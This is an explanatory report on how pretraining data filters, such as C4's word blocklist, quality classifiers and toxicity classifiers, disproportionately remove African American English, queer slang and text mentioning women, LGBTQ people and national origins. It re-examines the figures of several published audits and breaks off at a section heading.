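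The researchers then used FineWeb-Edu's scores to choose pages within a mix of topics and formats that suited both MMLU and HellaSwag. The HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5 and PIQA from 69.9 to 73.3, while MMLU hardly changed. The average reached 56.2. The classifier had therefore excluded some useful text, which the developers could have kept without giving up the gains on exam questions.

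Much of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier came from the mix of topics and formats it selected, rather than from finding better-written pages. Wettig and colleagues trained another model on pages with the same mix, but without using the classifier's scores to choose individual pages, and this kept up to 84% of the improvement. The same procedure worked much less well for DCLM's classifier, which therefore seems to detect something useful beyond topic and format.

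Nait Saada and colleagues also found that filtering raises test scores. They trained small models on text selected by similarity to several trusted collections. As the selection got stricter, the models generally did better on school science questions but often got worse at predicting the trusted text itself. The filtering had helped by removing pages unlike the trusted text, not by assembling a good copy of it, as developers often assume. The best results came from using the test's own questions as the trusted collection, so a benchmark score partly measures how closely the selected text matches the benchmark.

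They also asked whether the scores measured quality in a stricter sense. If some text is better to learn from, a model trained on it should do better even when tested on worse text. This effect appeared when they deliberately damaged documents, but not when they used the classifiers to select text. They concluded that the scores reflect similarity of style and subject more than general quality.

Stricter filtering eventually stops helping. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) imitated GPT-3's filter at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, 40 gigabytes, from each level. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell, and the strictest filter was almost never the best.

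Gao suspected that the classifier was discarding good text that didn't resemble upvoted web pages, so he measured how much of the remaining text looked like books. The proportion stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to decline earlier. Performance also fell on a test based on novels and another based on medical research, at somewhat stricter levels of filtering.

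Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when used as a target. A mild filter removes mostly spam, because spam looks least like the trusted text. A strict filter must also remove some acceptable pages, and among those, resemblance to the trusted text is a weaker sign of value. GPT-3's developers used a stricter setting than any Gao tested. His results don't establish a safe limit for FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, because the turning point differed between his tests and probably also depends on the classifier.

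## What filtering does to African American English and other dialects

The best-known figures on how filtering affects dialects come from a word blocklist, which removes any page that contains a listed word and is cruder than a quality classifier.

### C4 and its word blocklist

Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl to train its T5 model. The developers kept only pages that a language identifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or lacked closing punctuation, and then pages with fewer than five sentences. They also removed every page containing any word on a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

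In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published three versions of C4, so researchers can see what the blocklist removed.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as English, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these counts, the average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for the average remaining page, presumably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

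Much of what the list removed wasn't obscene. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. It also includes a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a single use of that word removes the whole page, regardless of who wrote it or why.

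### How a program infers dialect

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so Dodge and colleagues measured the language of the pages rather than the writers' race. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had fitted to 59.2 million geolocated tweets that American users sent in 2013 (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016).

Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet to a census area of 600 to 3,000 people and averaged the areas' racial make-up over each user's tweets. The model has four categories (African American, Hispanic, white and Asian), each with its own list of word frequencies. To fit it, a program repeatedly assigns every word in every tweet to one of the categories. The chance of assigning a word to category k is roughly proportional to:

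(how common the word is in k) × (other words in the tweet assigned to k + 10 × k's share of the population where the author tweets)

The average tweet had about nine words, so the neighbourhood carried about as much weight as the tweet itself during fitting. Web pages have no associated neighbourhood, so the model's output for them depends only on their words.

The African American category picked up recognisable features of the dialect. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as common in it as in the rest of the model. Phrases such as "I be tripping", in which "be" marks a habit, were 12 times as common in tweets by users the model linked strongly to this category as in tweets by those it linked to the white one.

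The other categories are less clear. The Asian category included Spanish words and was partly a catch-all for anything unusual, and Blodgett and colleagues weren't sure what the Hispanic category had learned. The model was also trained only on casual conversation, because they left out tweets with links and tweets by anyone with 1,000 or more followers. Applying it to web pages of several hundred words takes it well beyond the kind of text it was trained on.

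### Removal rates and retention ratios

Dodge and colleagues assigned each C4 document to its most probable category and compared the versions with and without the blocklist. The retention ratios in this table follow from their removal rates and the overall rate of 7.6%.

| Most likely category | Removal rate | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.63 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.74 |
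| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1.02 |
| Other English | 7.2% | 1.00 |

For African American English, the ratio is (1 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.076) ≈ 0.63. The blocklist therefore reduced the dialect's share of the corpus by more than a third, from about 0.11% to 0.07%. The published numbers are not fully consistent. White-aligned pages make up 97.8% of the final corpus, so the overall removal rate should be close to the 6.2% rate for those pages, not 7.6%. A lower overall rate would change the ratio only to about 0.62.

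*Data Caricatures*, a later paper by a team from Columbia and three other American universities, reports a similar result. The team applied the same model to both versions of C4. It labelled 447,032 documents as African American English (the paper calls it African American Language) in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, which implies a removal rate of 37% and a retention ratio of 0.68. The team doesn't explain why the removal rate differs from the earlier 42%.

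The blocklist removed pages in African American English at a much higher rate than average, but it can't be the main reason the dialect is scarce in C4. Only about one page in 900 was in the dialect before the blocklist was applied. If the blocklist had removed these pages at the average rate, C4 would contain about 132,000 more of them, or 0.04% of the corpus.

Earlier filters may also have removed African American English from C4. The developers removed 64% of the English pages between the first and second versions in the table of C4's sizes, and Dodge and colleagues don't report how this affected each dialect. The punctuation rule probably removed many lyrics and chat messages, since people often write them without full stops. Many speakers of African American English also write standard English online, so nobody knows how much of a complete crawl of the web would be in the dialect.

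### Twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* searched 12 corpora for documents that the model rated more likely to be African American English than anything else. It searched eight in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the other four: OLMo-mix, DCLM, RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb.

| Corpus | Share labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
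| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The estimates from samples are rough. RedPajama-v2's has a margin of error of 0.09 points, and the paper's own document counts would give 0.39%.

The share of African American English in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, is 200 times that in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The corpora also differ in their sources and dates, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. FineWeb-Edu is more comparable to FineWeb, the corpus it was selected from. The dialect's share is 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. By this rough estimate, scoring pages for educational value cut the dialect's share by 97%, while C4's much-criticised blocklist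 cut it by about a third.

Not all of that loss is collateral exclusion, because a corpus of teaching material has good reason to leave out song lyrics and small talk. These counts don't show how much of the loss is collateral.

### How much of the labelled text is in the dialect

To check the labels for *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 texts from C4. They often found no features of the dialect.

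| Model's probability of African American English | Documents in C4 | Texts in which readers found features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers found the fewest dialect features in the pages that the model was most confident were African American English. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A list of rappers is full of words that the model associates with Black neighbourhoods, whereas a real conversation also contains ordinary English. Blodgett and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern in the tweets they studied, where the dialect's grammar was most common at probabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 and rarer above that. Researchers who set a high threshold to be safe may therefore end up with worse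 examples.

The readers found features of the dialect in about 42% of the texts, weighted by the number of documents. If that held for everything the model labelled, the dialect's share of C4 would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. But the table covers at most about a fifth of the labelled documents, and the readers saw none of the rest, which had a probability below 0.5. The model must also miss some pages in the dialect, particularly long ones that are partly in standard English, so the true share could be higher or lower than either figure.

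The removal rate is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose a share p of the labelled pages is really in the dialect, and the blocklist removes a fraction g of these and a fraction h of the mislabelled ones. The measured removal rate is then:

pg + (1 − p)h

Suppose 40% of the pages labelled as dialect are real examples, and the blocklist removed 42% of all the labelled pages. It could have removed 60% of the mislabelled pages and 15% of the real ones, or it could equally have removed 20% of the mislabelled pages and 75% of the real ones.

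The readers found African American English more often among the texts that the blocklist had removed than among those it had kept, which suggests that g is larger than h. The true removal rate for the dialect may therefore be above 42%. This evidence is weak, because the blocklist had removed only a quarter of the texts they read.

The retention ratio of 0.63 is therefore best read as a measure of the retention of pages with vocabulary typical of tweets from Black American neighbourhoods. It is good evidence that the blocklist affected these pages disproportionately, but much weaker evidence of how much African American English C4 lost.

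### Keeping more text may mean keeping caricature

Text can contain features of a dialect without being a good example of it. Of the C4 texts in which the readers found features of African American English, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% didn't seem to be written by a person. The others included posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things, and forum posts that exaggerated it. Such judgements can be wrong. In an earlier study, annotators judged 21% of texts that people had written in the dialect to be unnatural or probably not by a human.

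If these proportions held for all labelled pages, only about a fifth would be natural examples by native speakers. C4 would then contain about 58,000 such documents, or one in 6,300.

Song lyrics are another complication. About 12% of the labelled documents in C4, and nearly 15% without the blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. The team considers these figures underestimates, because the collection is incomplete and websites often censor or respell lyrics. But eight tokens may be only six or seven words, so some matches could be everyday phrases. Hip hop is an important part of Black American culture, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from lyrics would poorly represent how people talk to a doctor or write to a colleague.

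The readers also considered 28.9% of the dialect texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both figures were higher without the blocklist, so the list did remove some of the text it was meant to catch. It missed many pages because their writers had respelled the listed words or replaced letters with asterisks. The three readers hardly agreed on what was appropriate, and they agreed on stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, so these percentages reflect individual opinions more than a shared standard.

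The blocklist changed both the amount and the kind of dialect that remained. The team used a program to detect 17 grammatical features, all of which became less frequent after filtering. The feature it had detected most often, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", became much rarer relative to the others. How much speakers use each feature varies by region and class, so the filter may have affected some speakers more than others.

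Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists. The readers' judgements complicate that advice, because dropping the list would bring back many lyrics and stereotypes along with ordinary writing. They don't justify keeping the list either, because it removes a conversation between friends as readily as a parody. A developer who wants natural examples of the dialect would probably have to look for them, and *Data Caricatures* warns that collecting more without the community's consent could endanger people's privacy.

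### Sixteen filters tested

Many developers now use classifiers instead of word blocklists, so *Data Caricatures* also tested 16 model-based filters. These included a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, several classifiers trained on reputable text, FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier, and large language models asked to rate each text.

The first test compared RedPajama-v2 documents that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be African American English with an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. After the team put each filter's scores on a common scale, 13 of the 16 filters gave the African American English documents a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal standard English.

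The size of these differences is uncertain. At that level of confidence, the readers had found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts they checked, so the test may partly have measured how filters treat text without those features, such as lists of rappers. The white-aligned documents were also about 50% longer on average, and many quality classifiers give longer documents higher scores. The team compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so the results don't give a removal rate or a retention ratio.

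A second test avoided the labelling problem by using three collections of known origin.

| Type of text | Documents | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed conversations | 11,787 | 59.9 |
| Hip hop and rap lyrics | 10,000 | 441.0 |
| Tweets | 50,000 | 19.7 |

Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the lyrics and tweets, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. The conversations come from recorded speech, so they contain the dialect's grammar but few of the spellings and slang terms common in tweets and lyrics. This suggests that unusual words and spellings affect the scores more than grammar does. If so, the filters may favour the most natural kind of text, but hardly any is available because few people publish transcripts of their conversations. The test had no matching conversations, lyrics or tweets by white speakers, so it cannot show how these scores compare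 with those for similar text in other dialects.

These tests all concern filters that judge single documents, and there is only indirect evidence about rules that judge a whole source. When the team checked the addresses of the labelled C4 pages against a list of about 99,000 popular websites, only 5% matched. A rule that kept only popular sites might remove most of this text, though the team doesn't say how many of C4's other pages would match. The share of such text in OpenWebText, which was built from links upvoted on Reddit, is about a quarter of the share in C4 without its blocklist. This is consistent with popularity rules removing such text, but the two corpora differ in many other ways.

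### When a dialect isn't recognised as English

Language identification can remove text in a dialect before its quality is tested. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that langid.py, a widely used language identifier, classified two example tweets in African American English as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

Blodgett and colleagues had measured how often this happens, using tweets grouped by author. The identifier rejected 13.2% of tweets by users whose language the dialect model linked strongly to African American neighbourhoods, and 7.6% of those by users it linked to white ones. The team then read 300 of the tweets that this identifier and Twitter's own had rejected, and found only three that were clearly in another language, so nearly all the rejections were mistakes. On this evidence, the identifier would reduce the amount of African American English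 relative to white-aligned English by about 6%, a much smaller effect than the blocklist's. The loss may be smaller still on web pages, which give an identifier far more text to analyse than tweets do.

*Dolma* reports that its language identifier, with a cutoff of 0.5, kept every document in a test of national varieties of English from nine countries. C4 used a different identifier and a much stricter cutoff of 0.99. Scores from *Dolma*'s toxicity classifier differed by less than five percentage points between subreddits for different countries, although this comparison assumes that the users of each subreddit were equally toxic.

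Simple quality rules may remove a slightly larger share of pages from some countries than from others. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, these rules removed 30% of English-language pages from Southern Asia, which includes India, and 26% of those from Northern Europe. But those figures don't separate the effect of the variety of English from the effect of the kinds of sites in each region.

Some varieties are scarce in corpora for reasons that may have little to do with filters. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the United States hosts 51.3% of C4's pages. By their estimate, India hosts 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures understate how much people there write, because many websites use servers abroad.

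Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British forms using 1,813 pairs, such as "-ize" and "-ise" spellings. American forms were more common in all six corpora. They accounted for 75% of the spellings and 67% of the vocabulary in C4. American spellings made up 77% in RefinedWeb, which has no word blocklist, and 73% in Wikipedia. Because the proportions are similar in corpora built so differently, the imbalance probably reflects what people publish more than what filters remove. Nayeem and Rafiei measured only the finished corpora, so their study gives no removal rates.

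For other varieties, the text is hard to find in the first place. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes this problem for Nigerian Pidgin, a close relative of English. Informal Pidgin sentences such as "abeg, you fit help me?" ("please, can you help me?") are fairly distinctive, but formal Pidgin can look identical to English, so a search for Pidgin also returns a lot of English.

The dialect model has no category for Pidgin either. The C4 lyrics it labelled as African American English include a song with the line "Catch am, catch am!", which appears to be Pidgin. The readers also found Hawaiian Creole among the labelled texts. A count based on this model can therefore include other communities' text as African American English and leave those communities' own losses unmeasured.

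## What filtering does to text that mentions women, LGBTQ people and national origins

A filter can also remove text because of whom it mentions, whatever kind of English the writer uses. An identity mention is a word or name that indicates a person's gender, sexuality, ethnicity, religion or origin. Auditors can count these mentions much more easily than they can identify who wrote a page. The main audits tested filters on single sentences, pages or captions, and none tested a rule that excludes a whole source or author.

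### Sexual orientation and C4's blocklist

Dodge and colleagues searched C4, with and without its word blocklist, for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as "lesbian", "Muslim", "women" and "African American". They gave each pattern a score called pointwise mutual information, which works out as:

score = log (removal rate of pages with the mention / removal rate of all pages)

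A score of 0 means the blocklist removed pages mentioning a word at the overall rate of 7.6%, and a higher score means it removed them more often. Words for sexual orientations had the highest scores: "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". Dodge and colleagues plotted the scores but didn't publish the removal rates, so nobody can calculate a retention ratio from the scores.

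The high score for "heterosexual" suggests that the blocklist tends to remove pages about sexuality, whether or not they concern a minority. The list includes "sex", which presumably also matches "same-sex", so it could remove a report on a same-sex marriage bill. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

Dodge and colleagues then read samples of 50 removed pages. They found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Because the samples were small, the true shares could be about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of these pages were therefore of the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, probably because pornographic sites use both words as labels, but the collateral exclusion is still large.

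The 69% of removed pages outside the largely sexual clusters included some hate speech, but also pages on religion, gaming and infant care. The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. Google's developers derived the English vocabulary from the filtered corpus, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Named men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how seven filters affect text that names people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl, used a program to find the names, and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify, and 79% of these mentions were of men.

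The table divides people into four groups by gender and origin, and shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
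| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions, and they generally removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The gap is clearest for C4's blocklist, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check. For Perspective, the difference between 0.13% and 0.11% is only four or five mentions in a sample, which is weak evidence of a gap. The filters showed no consistent pattern by origin. C4's blocklist removed more mentions of Western people, while Hatebase removed more mentions of post-colonial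 people.

The two quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why. Since such classifiers select largely by subject, the reason may be the kinds of pages where men's names appear.

Women's share of mentions can be misleading on its own, because a filter can raise it while removing many mentions of women. By the table's figures, C4's blocklist lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, a retention ratio of 0.99, while the OpenWebText classifier raises it to 24.7%, a ratio of 1.15. But the classifier removes about 9,100 mentions of women from each sample, about eight times as many as the blocklist's 1,100. A developer who looked only at women's share would prefer the classifier.

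Some of the gender gap comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the word and toxicity filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of that group's five most common occupations. Models were similarly overrepresented in the removed text about post-colonial women. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the full sample. If a developer wants to keep pornography out of a corpus, removing sentences about pornographic actors isn't collateral exclusion, but it still lowers women's share.

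Other removals look like mistakes. The word that most often triggered C4's blocklist was "dick", and some of the matches were presumably men called Dick, since every sentence in the test names a well-known person. Hatebase's five most frequent matches included "married to", which could remove a line from almost any biography.

The choice of filter also strongly affects which sentences are flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, although both are designed to detect toxic text.

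The benchmark probably understates the word blocklist's effect in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences, whereas C4's developers dropped a whole page if it contained one listed word. The results also cover only people well known enough to be in the database, so they are weak evidence about text on ordinary women and no evidence about text written by women.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

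In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended this work from famous names to words for gender and nationality. They used about 103,000 pages from the same crawl and tested four pretraining filters: C4's blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They compared these with three guardrails for finished models. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged.

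| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
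| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails they tested flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the three guardrails but for only one of the four filters, C4's blocklist. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Guardrails run after training, so they don't remove anything from a pretraining corpus. The evidence that pretraining filters flag these groups too often therefore comes mostly from C4's blocklist, which is a list of sexual words.

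### Why the flag rates are so high

In the earlier benchmark, the same blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates here only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, which is why the blocklist's rates are so much higher. The 76.8% for transgender people therefore doesn't mean that the blocklist would remove three-quarters of all sentences about them.

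This selection can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 200 in each case. The other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. The blocklist then caught 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group (200 of 400) and 80% of those about the second (200 of 250), although it flagged 2% of all sentences about each group. The same effect may explain part of the gap for transgender people, since two of the other filters flagged text about them less often.

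The published numbers don't quite fit this description of the sample either. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences had no flag. Either the sample or the cutoffs must differ from the description, so the percentages are best treated as rough comparisons.

The finding about women is better supported than the one about transgender people, because the earlier benchmark started from unselected sentences and found a similar gap for women with C4's blocklist. Dodge and colleagues included "trans" and "transgender" in their search, but the terms they single out as most likely to be removed all refer to sexual orientations.

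It is also unclear how much of the flagged text about transgender people is pornographic. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) examines queer identity terms in a large collection of images and captions and reports a strong association between the word "transsexual" and sexual topics. Even a pornography filter that made no mistakes would therefore remove some text containing such words.

### Central Americans

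The figures for Central Americans are the most extreme in the audit. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of their mentions, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. These rates seem very unlikely to hold for the web in general, since a guardrail would then block almost all news about Honduran elections or Mexican cooking.

The percentages rule out a tiny sample as the explanation. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the mentions, which must be at least one sentence, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%, which must be at least two. That requires a sample of at least 445 sentences, and all seven percentages for the region would fit a sample of 458. Some other groups in the audit have very small samples. The figures for Eastern Europe, for example, would fit a sample of just 63 sentences.

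More likely, most of the sentences came from one type of page, or even one website. Nearly all the sentences contained a word from a list of sexual terms, and two guardrails also flagged almost all of them, while the filters for insults and hate flagged few. Advertisements for pornography or escorts would produce this pattern, especially if they repeated the same sentence with small changes. The audit follows a United Nations scheme that includes Mexico in Central America, and "Mexican" may serve as a label on such sites, as "lesbian" does.

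The way the sentences were selected could explain the blocklist's 99.3%, because a sentence that the other filters don't flag can enter the sample only if the blocklist flags it. But it can't easily explain the guardrails' results, because the guardrails weren't used to select the sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates when they describe the audit's pipeline, a step that would have reduced the number of repeated advertisements in most real corpora. They also calculated the margins of error for these rates as if every sentence were independent, but 400 sentences from one template are closer to one observation than to 400. Counting the websites these sentences came from would settle the question. Until somebody does, the result is poor evidence about how filters treat Central Americans.

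### What two readers would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged.

Some of these sentences are clear cases of collateral exclusion. Dolma's classifier flagged an explanation of how doctors scrape the skin to examine a wart, and a student wanted to keep it as health information. The students would also have kept a sentence, apparently from a film or theatre review, that compares a drag queen in the story to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

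The 88.5% is the share of flagged sentences that the students considered acceptable, not a false positive rate. It doesn't represent flagged text in general, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are more likely to have been flagged by mistake than sentences that every system flags.

An invented example shows how much the share of disagreements in a sample can affect the result. Suppose the systems agree on 90% of flagged sentences and disagree on 10%, and readers would keep 60% of the first group and 95% of the second. Readers would then keep 63.5% of all flagged sentences, but 91.5% of a sample in which disagreements make up 90%.

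The students agreed moderately with each other. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but most sentences were easy to keep, and their kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.46 out of 1. If both removed sentences equally often, these figures imply that each removed about 17% of the sentences, and that the other student also removed only a little over half of those.

The students also applied a broader test than most developers would. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, and some of their reasons for keeping text had nothing to do with filter errors. One student would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which all three guardrails had flagged, because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. A developer who wants to exclude sexual advertising would consider that removal correct. The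 audit doesn't break down the students' answers by the group mentioned, so it can't show whether mistakes were more common in text about women or transgender people.

### Harmless sentences in queer slang

Text that people have already judged harmless gives a cleaner measure of mistakes. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. They read every sentence and published only those they considered harmless. Volunteers, most of them presumably from the communities concerned, then checked about an eighth of the collection and mostly agreed.

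All the sentences were harmless, but Dolma's classifier flagged 7.81% of them as toxic, and a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate speech flagged 31.16%. HateBERT's rate was far higher than the roughly 0.1% in the 2026 audit, which used another version of the model, so one can tell little about how strict a classifier is from its name alone.

Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some without slurs scored just as high, including sentences with drag slang such as "throw shade" and "drag family". Drag slang has roots in African American and Latino communities. However, Veloso and colleagues didn't run the classifiers on harmless slang from other groups, such as gamers or soldiers, who might have a similar share of their sentences flagged.

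### Images and captions

A filter can produce a similar result without looking for offensive text. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a filter for training data that pairs images with captions. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matches its image, and keeps the highest-scoring 30% of pairs. The researchers ran it on 12.8 million pairs and searched the captions with the 22 patterns that Dodge and colleagues had used.

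Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Pornography is a less likely explanation here because the dataset's developers had already tried to remove sexual material, though some remained. The captions may come from websites where captions are less accurate, and Hong and colleagues don't claim that the words themselves caused the low scores.

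In a sample of about 11,000 images showing a single face, filtering reduced women's share of the faces from about 41% to 38%, a retention ratio of 0.92. These shares are based on a program that classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. But captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, partly because the filter favours English captions, 48% of which passed.

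In the same audit, news sites in the United States and Britain had much higher pass rates than news sites elsewhere, and stock photo and shopping sites had the highest rates. The filter judged each pair separately, so these differences come from decisions about individual pairs rather than about whole sources.

### Websites made by and for these groups

The audits of identity mentions reveal little about a group's own websites. A lesbian hiking club may rarely use the word "lesbian" in its trip reports, while a pornographic site may use it on every page.

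The filter's mistakes are concentrated on sites that are mainly about a sensitive subject, so a limit on each site's share of flagged pages can exclude these sites entirely. A corpus could then include a general newspaper's articles about gay people but leave out what gay people publish for one another.

The measured error rates for slang are high enough for a filter to exclude a whole forum. If every post on a forum were like the sentences in *SLAyiNG*, Dolma's classifier would flag 7.8% of them, which is over a 5% limit on flagged posts. If the classifier made no other mistakes, the forum would exceed that limit once 64% of its posts contained such slang. With the stricter version of HateBERT, 16% would be enough.

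A quality classifier could have opposite effects on text about women and text by women. In the benchmark, such classifiers raised women's share of mentions of well-known people. But in Lucy and colleagues' audit of "about" pages, similar classifiers were especially likely to remove the websites of quilters and wedding planners, many of whom are presumably women. Neither study recorded the writers' gender.

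A website blocklist could also do less harm than a word blocklist. If a developer first removes pornographic sites by address, as RefinedWeb's pipeline does, that eliminates many pages that use "lesbian" or "Mexican" as a sexual label, so there is less reason to filter the remaining pages by word. A sex education site or a magazine for transgender readers would then stay in the corpus unless the list's maintainers had classed it as adult.

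## How well filtered models understand and write the excluded groups' language

When a filter removes a group's text, the model is trained on fewer examples of that group's writing. It may then predict their words less accurately, misinterpret their questions and give them worse answers. Many audits have measured how much text filters remove, and a 2021 experiment showed that removing that text can raise prediction error more for some groups than for others. There is less evidence that this leads to worse answers, and most of it comes from models altered after pretraining or from comparisons of language varieties that differ in many ways.

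### Measuring prediction error

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicted a text, using the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the n tokens that actually appeared:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better.

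Suppose a model gives the words of "They are working late" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the inverse of its fourth root, which is 4. In African American English, "They be working late" means that they often work late. If the model gives "be" a probability of only 1/64 and the other words keep their probabilities, the product falls to 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

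Many papers report loss instead, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 11%.

A fair test of whether a filter made a model worse at a dialect compares two models that differ only in the filter, using the same text for both. High perplexity on the dialect doesn't prove that the filter caused harm, because varied spelling and slang are hard for any model to predict.

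### Training with and without a toxicity filter

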